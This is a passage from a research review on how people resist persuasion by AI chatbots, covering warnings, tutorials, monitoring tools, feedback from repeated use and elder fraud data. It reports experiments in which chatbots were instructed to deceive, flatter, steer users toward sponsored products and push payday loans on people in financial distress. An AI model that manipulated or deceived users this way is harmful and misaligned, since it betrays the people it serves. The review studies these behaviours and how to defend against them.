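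Some people first read a four-sentence warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue.

Orchinik and Rand calculate that warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The effect looks smaller in points. On a 100-point scale, unwarned people moved about 8 points on average, and warned people moved about 2 points less, a reduction of about a quarter.

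The figures differ because they were averaged differently. For the percentage, the researchers calculated the reduction separately for each topic or style of argument, then averaged the percentages, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The first study probably influenced the result most, because each of its percentages is based on about a thousand people, compared with about fifty in the second. The 8-point average is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. So the warning removed somewhere between a quarter and a half of the change, depending on the averaging method.

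Both shares may understate the protection. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time, even if nobody has argued with them. Because the chatbot usually argued against the first answer, this drift looks like persuasion. A warning presumably doesn't reduce the drift. If so, it removed a larger share of the real persuasion than of the measured change.

In the second study, people given the general warning moved 3.2 points less than unwarned people, a borderline result (p = 0.053) with a confidence interval from 6.5 points less to no difference. A third group, who were also told which side the chatbot would argue for, moved 3.5 points less than unwarned people. The extra detail had no detectable additional effect, as Wood and Quinn's analysis of older forewarning studies would predict, but a study this imprecise could easily have missed a difference of a point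 or two. Warned people were somewhat more likely to quit partway through, but leaving out the group with the most dropouts barely changed the overall result.

As in the older forewarning experiments, people must have resisted with defenses they already had. This counts against the view that persuasion knowledge gives people little protection against any persuader. It doesn't decide between the other two views, because both imply that people will resist a chatbot once they know it has an aim. It does suggest that people need to be told about the aim. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, readers who were told only that an AI had written a message were persuaded as much as everyone else.

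### Why a warning did less in the bookshop

In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points. Persuasion had raised that share by 34.4 percentage points compared with a chatbot that gave neutral descriptions. The table uses the neutral chatbot as the baseline so that these results can be compared with those of the political experiment.

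| | Political conversation | Bookshop |
|---|---|---|
| What people learned | Models can be prompted to persuade and may present one side | The chatbot would promote some books, and which ones |
| Task | Discuss a topic on which they had just given an opinion | Choose one book to receive |
| Outcome | Change of opinion, mostly on 100-point scales | Whether they chose a sponsored book |
| Reduction in the AI's effect | 48% | 17% |
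| 95% confidence interval | 37% to 60% less | 37% less to 3% more |
| People compared | 3,208 | 804 |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If the label and warning had halved the effect of persuasion, about 17 percentage points fewer people would have chosen a sponsored book, and a study of this size would very likely have detected that. But it could have missed a reduction of a third. Since the political warning may have reduced persuasion by only a quarter, the two results could be closer than they look.

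The wording may explain some of the difference. The political warning described how a chatbot can slant what it presents, while the label didn't. Salvi and colleagues also found that the models sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality.

The task probably matters at least as much. A person choosing a book often has no earlier opinion to defend but still has to pick something. Even if they are suspicious of the promoted book, they still don't know which of the other four is good. Participants also had little reason to avoid the sponsored books, which were on average no worse than the others.

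The studies also measured different outcomes. A small doubt is enough to move a slider by two points, but it changes a person's choice of book only if they come to prefer another one. People may also lower the opinion they report when a researcher asks for it, as Eisend and colleagues suggest they do with brands. The first political study included a choice between two organizations that might receive a $100 donation, but Orchinik and Rand combined that choice with four opinion questions in their main result.

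An experiment could separate these explanations by giving book buyers the political warning and making some of the promoted books plainly worse than the rest.

### Playing the part of a model

Training takes longer than a warning and is meant to teach people something they can use later. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a 15-minute online tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play the role of a language model being trained. They first predict the next word in a sentence, then learn to answer questions by imitating examples. Finally, they try to pick which of two acceptable answers a scoring system would reward. Along the way, they produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

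The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to the tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to a GPT-4o chatbot in one of three scenarios. The first chatbot asked for a donation to Save the Children. The second, a stand-in for a fraudster, tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause. The third helped people book a hotel in New York and favored certain "Featured" hotels. The table shows how often the chatbot succeeded.

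| Scenario | People | After the video | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 106 | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money for no cause | 76 | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Featured hotel | 92 | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 274 | 59.4% | 48.2% |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Fan and colleagues report that the odds of the chatbot succeeding were 42% lower after the tutorial (odds ratio 0.58, interval 0.35 to 0.96). The true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 65%. None of the three scenarios showed a reliable effect by itself, and in a related analysis the overall effect just missed significance (p = 0.053). Participants also knew they wouldn't lose real money. The result is encouraging for such a short tutorial, but the evidence is weak.

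It is also unclear why the tutorial worked, if it did. People who took it rated their knowledge of AI higher, but those with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. The tutorial group was hardly more confident than the other group that they would notice an AI influencing them. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount after the video as after the tutorial, so lower trust doesn't explain the difference either.

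### More discerning or only warier

The charity scenario is a useful test because most people wouldn't want training to reduce donations to a real charity. The tutorial reduced donations to Save the Children by 6.7 percentage points and payments to the mock fraudster by 6.2. If people had become more discerning, payments to the fraudster should have fallen much more than donations. The sample was too small to rule out a real difference between the two effects, but Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build a general resistance.

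Fan and colleagues also see signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the others did ($72 compared with $63) and less to the mock fraudster ($43 compared with $61). But only 11 people in each group paid the fraudster anything, and the money was imaginary. People who had taken the tutorial also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, which Fan and colleagues count in the tutorial's favor because they class that scenario as ethical. Yet by their own coding, 23% of that chatbot's sentences presented information in a biased way and 15% appealed to scarcity, so the higher rating looks like poorer discernment.

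*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* provides stronger evidence that warnings can also weaken good advice. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk them out of it. Some people first read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed toward the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning reduced the correction by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had held their belief strongly, 34.4% of those who saw no warning reversed it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest one.

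Warned people still paid attention, and they wrote more and argued back more, much like the students in the early forewarning experiments. Arguing back is often a good way to resist a dishonest persuader, but here it helped people defend a mistake. The warning appealed to party loyalty, which may have made their thinking more one-sided than a neutral warning would have.

Orchinik and Rand's warning lowered people's trust in generative AI by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. This offers some reassurance that the warning didn't make people distrust AI in general, but they could still reject a good argument from the chatbot in front of them. The chatbots in these studies were always instructed to persuade, and the topics had reasonable arguments on both sides, so the studies didn't test whether people could recognize an honest adviser. Orchinik and Rand say future work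 should test whether warnings also weaken persuasion that benefits people.

If a warning reduces the influence of good and bad advice about equally, its value depends on where people see it. It would probably help on a shopping site whose chatbot earns commission. In an app that gives mostly accurate advice about medicines, it could do more harm than good.

### Asking the chatbot for a table

People can also change the advice they get instead of guarding against it. A car dealer is unlikely to give a customer a neutral comparison of every car in the area, even when asked. A chatbot follows instructions from its user as well as from the company that runs it, so the same request may work.

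Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested this with twelve models in *Just Ask for a Table*. Each model played an assistant on a travel site, with hidden instructions to favor sponsoring airlines. A simulated user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and another with a similar schedule at $500 to $700. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight, depending on what the user added to the request.

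| What the user added | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The user's request worked better than changing the company's instructions. When those instructions were to serve only the customer, GPT-4o still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time.

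The title overstates the table's effect, because the request that worked best also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction worked nearly as well without a table. It works for flights because prices are easy to compare and the sponsored flight cost about twice as much. It would do little for someone choosing among novels at similar prices, or pensions whose costs are hard to see. A model instructed to persuade could also fill a table with slanted entries, such as a caveat beside every rival product, but the researchers didn't test that.

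Users also have to think of asking for a comparison. Someone who has noticed nothing wrong has no particular reason to ask, although a person who always asks is protected even without noticing anything. Asking is least likely to help people in trouble. In a separate test, a simulated user described money problems to a chatbot instructed to promote payday lenders, and the two OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 conversations. Maier and colleagues doubt that informing users better or comparing prices would help in that situation, because a person in financial distress is in no position to shop around.

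### Tools that flag manipulation during a chat

Software can monitor a chatbot's messages and flag persuasion tactics. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) built such a tool and tested it with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money toward high-risk decisions.

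About half the people used the tool. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. When they clicked on the reply, the tool highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained how it might be influencing them. People with the tool moved 3.3 points out of 100 toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, 78% less than the 15.3 points for people without it.

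This is a large effect, but the tool had information that no real tool would have. The chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply, and the tool displayed that choice. When Smith and colleagues asked a language model to identify tactics from the text alone, its answers barely matched those of two human judges (0.01 to 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judges agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.35 to 0.49.

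The experiment also had no group that saw the opening notice without the tags, so the notice might have produced much of the effect. The chatbot had instructions to back off when someone resisted, whereas a real persuader might try harder.

People's actions may have changed less than their opinions. The tool lowered their rating of the chatbot's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations, but lowered their intention to follow at least some of its advice by only 0.52. Even with the tags on screen, they challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, argued with what it said in 28%, and carried on with the conversation in about 40%.

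In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that had to detect manipulation on its own. They asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a GPT-4o chatbot. At set points the chatbot tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or describing one hotel much more warmly than another. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, checked each exchange. When it flagged possible manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and asked the person to think again. Some people could dismiss this warning, while others had to write a reply before going on. Two other groups were instead briefed on manipulative patterns beforehand.

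| Defense | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |

Of the four defenses, only the warning that people could dismiss made a reliable difference compared with no defense. But each group had just 30 people, and the defenses didn't differ reliably from one another, so a briefing may work nearly as well as a live warning.

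The hotel choice helps explain the weak result in the bookshop. The chatbot promoted the more expensive, lower-rated of two hotels, and people could look both up on Google. Half the people with no defense chose it, compared with 13% of those who got live warnings they could dismiss. A warning may work better when the promoted option is worse and people can check, although this evidence comes from one choice made by 60 people.

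Live warnings didn't make people report more manipulation, either during the chat or afterward. Across the whole experiment, 80% of people never used the button for marking a manipulative message. The warnings may have produced resistance without detection, making people pause without persuading them that anything was wrong. People may also have seen little point in marking a message that a warning had just flagged.

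The tool gave many false alarms. In the group that could dismiss the warnings, about a third of the warnings came after replies in which the researchers had planned no manipulation, and human judges found almost no manipulation in a sample of such replies. People may therefore have become warier of everything the chatbot suggested. The main measure counts only manipulative suggestions, so it can't show whether people also rejected harmless ones.

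Even a tool that identified every tactic correctly might flag the wrong replies. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports on 1,035 conversations between people and AI in which the manipulative tactics that existing methods identified did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. A tool could flag every compliment and miss a flat description of a rival book, even though flat descriptions had one of the strongest links with what people chose in the bookshop. The paper recommends looking for likely effects on beliefs instead of tactics. Language models can already predict those effects to some extent, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but their estimates of the size of the effects are systematically wrong.

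### Whether the protection lasts

No experiment has yet shown that a warning, a tutorial or a flagging tool protects people from an AI's influence beyond the session in which they received it. Orchinik and Rand measured opinions right after the conversation, and Fan and colleagues tested people minutes after the tutorial.

Older research suggests that the effect of a single warning may not last. In Wood and Quinn's analysis, warnings had no detectable effect when people filled out a short questionnaire and waited a few minutes between the warning and the message. Repeating the warning may not solve this, since Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people paid less attention to warnings they had seen many times. The effect of training may last longer, as it did for Sagarin and colleagues' students. None of the AI experiments used the method that worked best for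 those students, showing them that a tactic had just fooled them.

A trial could use an everyday chatbot service like the one Velez and colleagues built. Researchers would randomly assign users to a single warning, a weekly warning, a tutorial or nothing. A day, a month or six months later, without any reminder, the chatbot would recommend a product for users to buy with their own money, which the researchers would refund. It would recommend a sponsor's inferior product to half the users and give the other half an honest recommendation for the product that suited them best.

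The protection would have lasted if warned or trained users still turned down the inferior product more often than other users. They would have become more discerning if they also accepted the honest recommendation as often as the others. Each user should face only one such test, because discovering the first test would itself train them. The trial would need nearly 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the 5.7 percentage points in the bookshop.

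## Do people learn from repeated dealings with an AI?

People who use a chatbot every day get a lot of advice, but this can teach them to resist bad advice only if they find out which advice was bad. A woman who gets home and sees that her new coat looks dreadful can learn from the purchase because she discovers the mistake that same evening and remembers who praised the coat.

### An adviser that is always wrong

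Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how sure they were of each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). In the first two experiments, people got about half right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions by text with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

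The adviser was usually a language model told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, its answers were always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. It backed the participant's own answer in two of these conversations and opposed it in the other two. In the fifth, it always opposed the participant's answer. Some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, grouped by how often the adviser had been right in the first four.

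| Experiment and adviser | Fifth question | Feedback | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | The one they were surest about, and right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | The one they were surest about, and right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
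| 4: GPT-5 | One they felt sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4: Another participant | One they felt sure about | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

With feedback, people learned to discount a bad adviser. Without it, they followed an adviser that had been wrong four times about as readily as one that had been right four times. The difference, 38% versus 48%, could be due to chance. The third experiment is the most convincing because it randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback, whereas the first two ran at different times.

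The students without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But rejecting its false claims didn't make them warier of it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

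People also need some knowledge of a subject to notice errors in it. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when people were 90% confident in their first answer, a model arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a falsehood. When people were 50% confident, the advantage was about 1 point. People tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, so their confidence will often be closer to 50%.

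### A lesson about one adviser

Feedback seems to have taught people something narrower than persuasion knowledge. In the third experiment, some students had no conversation and saw only a line naming the answer the AI recommended. With feedback, 25% switched to the AI's answer if the AI had been right before, and 6% if it had been wrong. The AI's record affected these students even though the line contained no flattery or clever argument to see through. Students who did talk with the AI may likewise have learned only that this adviser was usually wrong. That is knowledge of the persuader, one of the three kinds of knowledge in Friestad and Wright's model, and it might not help much with a different chatbot. None of the experiments tested this with a new adviser.

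Feedback can also make people easier to mislead. The adviser that had been right four times talked 67% of students who had received feedback out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Each group had roughly 50 students, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback had confirmed the adviser's good record, which seems to have made its false claim more convincing. An older experiment, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), similarly found that feedback increased people's trust in an AI overall but reduced it after a bad experience. A chatbot that has been right about train times and recipes for a year might therefore be more persuasive when it recommends the wrong pension.

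This complicates one of Jones and colleagues' main conclusions, that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than earned. Participants went along with GPT-5 in 83% of the first conversations in which it opposed them. After it had given four right answers, they did so in 90%, a rise that could be due to chance. But trust that starts at 83% has little room to grow. A fairer comparison uses only first conversations in which GPT-5 was no more likely to be right than in the last one. The rise is then from 74% to 90%, which is just statistically significant. So a good record probably does increase trust, particularly when people start out sure of their own answer.

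Across all the conversations in the fourth experiment, GPT-5 got people to agree with it 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, and about half the time they had to argue against the answer they had first given themselves. Even when they were right, some explained their answers badly. That may be why a good record didn't reliably make them more persuasive, though it made GPT-5 much more persuasive. People who got feedback evidently learned from an AI's mistakes, and they adjusted more to an AI's record than to a person's. But they trusted the AI so much to begin with that GPT-5, after being wrong half the time, was still about as persuasive as a human who had been right every time.

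### Judging an adviser and relying on it

People can recognize that an adviser is unreliable and still follow it. In the first experiment, students who had dealt with the always-wrong adviser rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the always-right adviser. They rated the frequency of its errors at 5.6, compared with 3.0 for the always-right one. Yet 61% had just switched to its answer in the last conversation.

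The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Students had little confidence in their own answer to the last question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Students gave their ratings after a fifth round of feedback, so some may have lost faith in the adviser only then. People can also follow an adviser's advice about canoes without trusting it with their savings. Still, each question had only two answers, so students could have picked the one that a consistently wrong adviser didn't recommend, but most who had seen it fail four times didn't do this.

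Without feedback, students' ratings of the advisers also didn't match their behavior. In the second experiment, they thought that the always-wrong adviser made more errors than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0), but followed both equally. They seem to have noticed some difference between the advisers without acting on it.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on chatbots' false statements, distinguishes between being skeptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all of the 18 studies reviewed measured reliance, but few measured skepticism. So when people followed bad advice, it is often unclear whether they missed the problem or had doubts and followed it anyway. The remedies differ, because someone who has doubts may need an easier way to check more than another warning. In one of the studies,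 telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice.

Relying on a doubtful adviser can also be sensible. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of people who use chatbots in daily life, found that they were weighing what they gained against the harm an error might do, more than deciding whether to trust the chatbot. By that reasoning, a chatbot that is sometimes wrong is good enough for choosing a soup recipe. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) similarly describes a field study of logistics professionals who came to trust an AI over time even though they recognized its imperfections.

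But many people don't seem to become more cautious when a mistake would do them more harm. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice. They were no less likely to follow advice with serious consequences, and more than 60% did so even when the stakes were high. The researchers filtered out harmful advice, and much of the rest may have been worth following, so these people weren't necessarily gullible. Considering the possible harm also helps only with mistakes people can imagine, and someone who doesn't suspect that a sponsor is behind a recommendation won't consider that risk.

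### Mistakes and motives

Learning that an AI adviser is often wrong is different from learning that it was told to mislead. Jones and colleagues asked students how likely it was that the adviser had made errors, and how likely it was that someone had told it to argue for a wrong answer. Students rated the two explanations almost equally likely for the always-wrong adviser, averaging 5.7 out of 7 for errors and 5.9 for instructions. The instructions were the true cause, since GPT-4.5 could answer the questions correctly when nobody told it to mislead.

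The students had little evidence to judge the adviser by, so it would be unfair to blame them. An adviser that guesses between two answers will be wrong four times in a row about once in 16 attempts. The adviser's wrong answers also had no common feature, such as benefiting the same sponsor. However, the consent form had mentioned deception, so the students may have been more suspicious than ordinary users.

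The best clue to an adviser's motive is who benefits from their mistakes. If a shop assistant's bad recommendations consistently favor the more expensive coat, the cause is more likely to be commission than carelessness, since a careless assistant would sometimes recommend the cheaper one by mistake. To see that pattern in a chatbot, a user would have to discover several bad recommendations and notice who benefited from each.

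### The part that flattery played

To see which tactics worked, Jones and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 3,563 conversations. When a model opposed the participant, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. The odds of success were about two and a half times as high if the adviser flattered the participant in its opening message, after controlling for factors including whether the participant initially disagreed. Misleading statements were also associated with success, but less consistently.

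This doesn't show that flattery changed people's minds, because the researchers didn't assign it at random. An adviser may praise people who are already starting to agree. Looking only at opening messages reduces that problem, but some participants may have sounded persuadable from the start. Luettgau and colleagues also found that people followed advice more often after more flattering conversations, but that was also a correlation, from an exploratory analysis.

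Flattery can't explain most of the AI's success. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, but still persuaded people far more often than human advisers did. If flattery does work, though, five conversations with a flattering AI weren't enough to make people discount it.

### What a bad purchase teaches

Someone who buys a bad coat gets quick and fairly clear feedback. She can look in the mirror, ask a friend or take it back to the shop, and she knows whose advice she took. Buyers learn less from many other purchases. A reader who is bored by a sponsored novel, for example, may simply conclude that it wasn't for her.

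Advice on personal matters is often even harder to learn from. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary and career advice can arrive late, and that a failed job application may have many causes. Historical and political questions may never get a decisive answer. Results can also hide a loss. A pension of £10,000 that grows by 5% a year becomes about £43,200 in 30 years. If the saver follows advice that adds a fee and cuts the growth to 4.5%, it becomes about £37,500. He has lost more than £5,000, but he sees that his money has nearly quadrupled, so he may well feel grateful for the advice.

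Feeling better afterward is also a weak test of a chatbot's advice, because users could easily give the advice too much credit. In Luettgau and colleagues' experiment, people who said they had followed GPT-4o's advice rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better. The same was true in a comparison group that had talked to it about hobbies. By the follow-up, discussing a personal problem had improved people's well-being no more than chatting about hobbies had.

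In *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations that Komissarov summarized, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that some users sent personal messages the chatbot had drafted and then regretted it. One recurring comment was "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users had a quick and personal result to learn from, but the researchers could see this only because the users came back and said so. Most ratings are probably closer to first impressions, which may be why users rated the riskier conversations higher.

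An AI's mistakes are easiest to prove when people can check its answer against a correct one. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. The correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website, so anyone could compare the two. Someone who gets poor advice about a quarrel with a friend has no similar source to check it against.

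### More use, and more feedback

People who use a chatbot repeatedly without being able to find out whether its advice is good may simply grow to like it more. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Over the five days, participants came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, felt closer to it and became more willing to take its advice. These increases were small (0.08 to 0.19 standard deviations per session) and occurred whether or not the chatbot knew anything personal about the user. The study didn't test whether the advice was good, so the increases may have been justified. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a month-long study, people also agreed with an AI more often over time.

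These results are in some tension with the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which reliance on GPT-4.5 did not change from one conversation to the next. But people in that experiment were already following the adviser most of the time. The experiment also lasted a single session and measured answers to quiz questions, whereas much of the increase over five days was in people's opinion of the chatbot.

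Even immediate feedback doesn't always change people's expectations. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which 240 people each did 30 short tasks in grammar, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. In each task, they saw an AI's answer, chose whether to use it, and learned whether it was right. They then estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the estimate didn't change.

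When people did revise their estimates, they changed them on average by nearly as much as an ideal reasoner would have, and they were more likely to revise them after a surprising result. People may therefore learn about an AI in occasional jumps. That would fit Komissarov's idea that users start to check a chatbot's answers after a failure gets them into trouble, but it would also mean that many small disappointments have no effect. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged estimate could hide a small change of mind, or just reflect people's habit of picking round numbers.

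### What a study over months would need

The experiments by Jones and colleagues are the closest test so far of whether experience protects people, but their conditions were very different from ordinary use. Three of the four experiments used undergraduates at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The finding that people who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade comes from these student experiments. All five conversations took place in one session, and nobody earned or lost money by being right or wrong. GPT-4.5 has since been withdrawn, and GPT-5 is no longer a current model. People may also defer to an AI more readily on physics puzzles than on politics, where they have opinions to defend.

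Feedback in these experiments was either immediate and authoritative or absent, while feedback in real life mostly falls in between. A longer study should therefore vary when people learn that they were given bad advice. Researchers could give volunteers a shopping assistant for six months and have it occasionally recommend a sponsor's inferior product. Some users would learn about each bad recommendation the next day, some a month later and some only at the end. Among those who found out, half would hear only that the product was inferior, and half would also hear that a sponsor had paid for the recommendation. If the second half became more resistant, it would suggest that people need to learn the motive behind a bad recommendation as well as the fact that it was bad.

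The researchers would have to record what people thought of each recommendation, whether they checked it and what they bought. Asking people too often would make them suspicious, so the researchers should infer most of this from behavior, such as opening a rival shop's page. Luettgau and colleagues had to rely on people to report whether they had followed advice. As in a trial of warnings, some users should get an honest assistant for comparison.

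At the end, all participants should deal with a new chatbot and a human salesperson. Those who had learned only that the first assistant was unreliable would be no better at resisting the new chatbot. Those who had learned how it steered them, for example by playing down the alternatives, should recognize the same tactic in the new chatbot and perhaps in the salesperson.

Such a study looks feasible. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long randomized trial with 20 sessions. An AI that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood at first, but the effect shrank as the sessions went on. A single session would not have shown this decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share buying the inferior product, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to finish,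 so they would have to recruit more. Akbulut and colleagues lost about 10% of their participants in five days. Over six months, users who felt misled would probably be among the first to quit. Researchers should follow up those who quit, because the people who had learned the most could otherwise be missing from the results.

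## Are older people easier for an AI to persuade?

If people learn about persuasion from experience, older people should know the most about it, because they have heard more sales pitches and regretted more purchases. But they may also have become slower or more forgetful, which could make that knowledge harder to use. Researchers disagree about which effect matters more, and most of their evidence concerns human fraudsters rather than AI.

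### Two opposed expectations

In Friestad and Wright's model, people keep adding to their persuasion knowledge throughout adult life, so we would expect older people to recognize more tactics than younger people. But age is only a rough measure of this knowledge, because people learn little from bad advice if they never find out it was bad.

The second expectation comes from research on cognitive decline. Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Age differences in trust and fraud*, point out that cognitive decline makes older adults more prone to false memories and distraction, and slower to process information. A distracted person may miss a tactic, and someone who processes information slowly may still be weighing a salesperson's first claim when they hear the third. Someone with a poor memory for sources may remember a claim that a hearing aid is the best on the market but forget that it came from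 the manufacturer's chatbot.

Some researchers also think older people are too trusting. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the risk factors for online fraud. But Judges, Gallant and colleagues surveyed 151 Canadians aged 60 to 90 for *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* (2017) and found that fraud victims were about as trusting as the other participants. The victims rated their own cognitive abilities lower, although being defrauded could make people doubt their abilities.

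A typed conversation may suit older people better than a phone call. A chatbot waits for an answer, and the user can scroll up and reread a claim, so slow processing should matter less. But forgetting where a claim came from could matter as much as it does with a human salesperson.

The three views of persuasion knowledge have different implications for older people. If the skill carries over to AI, their extra knowledge should help them against a chatbot. If AI doesn't trigger the skill, they wouldn't use that knowledge, so it couldn't make up for any decline. If the skill gives little protection against anyone, knowing more tactics wouldn't help them much against a chatbot or a salesperson.

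### How often people lose money, and how much

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects fraud complaints and publishes an annual report on those from people aged 60 and over. *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says* (Almazora, 2026) reports that older adults were 14% less likely than people aged 18 to 59 to report losing money to fraud in 2025, after adjusting for group size.

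Older people who lost money tended to lose more than younger people. The median reported loss was about $900 for people 60 and over and $2,000 for those 80 and over, the highest of any age group. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, reports that the median in the FTC's 2024 figures was $1,000 for people in their 70s and about $417 for people in their 20s.

Older adults' total reported losses rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $3 billion in 2025, but 70% of the money came from the 6% of loss reports that were above $100,000. Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, puts the number of loss reports at about 123,000, which implies an average loss of about $24,000, or 27 times the median. HousingWire reports that people aged 60 and over who complained to the FBI in 2025 lost an average of $38,500, which is probably also far more than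 the typical victim lost.

The age gap also depends on the kind of fraud. The table shows how likely older adults were to report a loss in 2025, compared with younger adults.

| Kind of loss | People aged 60 and over |
|---|---|
| Any fraud | 14% less likely |
| Any loss above $100,000 | More than twice as likely |
| Romance scam | 48% more likely |
| Prize or sweepstakes scam | 112% more likely |
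| Tech-support scam | 324% more likely |

In a tech-support scam, a scammer claims by phone or pop-up message that the target's computer has a problem and offers to fix it. Someone who has never been comfortable with computers may find this easier to believe, whatever their age. Younger adults were more likely to report losses to online shopping fraud. In the 2024 data, they were also much more likely to report losses to job scams, which is unsurprising since most people over 70 aren't looking for work.

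### What the complaints leave out

The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. When so few victims complain, a small age difference in willingness to complain could produce the whole 14% gap. For example, if 5% of younger victims and 4.3% of older victims complained, the gap would appear even if both groups were defrauded at the same rate.

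It isn't clear whether older or younger victims are more likely to report fraud. *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging* attributes underreporting among older victims partly to embarrassment and fear of losing their independence. An 82-year-old man who has sent $5,000 to a fraudster may not tell anyone if he thinks his children will take over his bank account. If older victims hide more losses than younger ones, the true gap is smaller than 14%, or even reversed.

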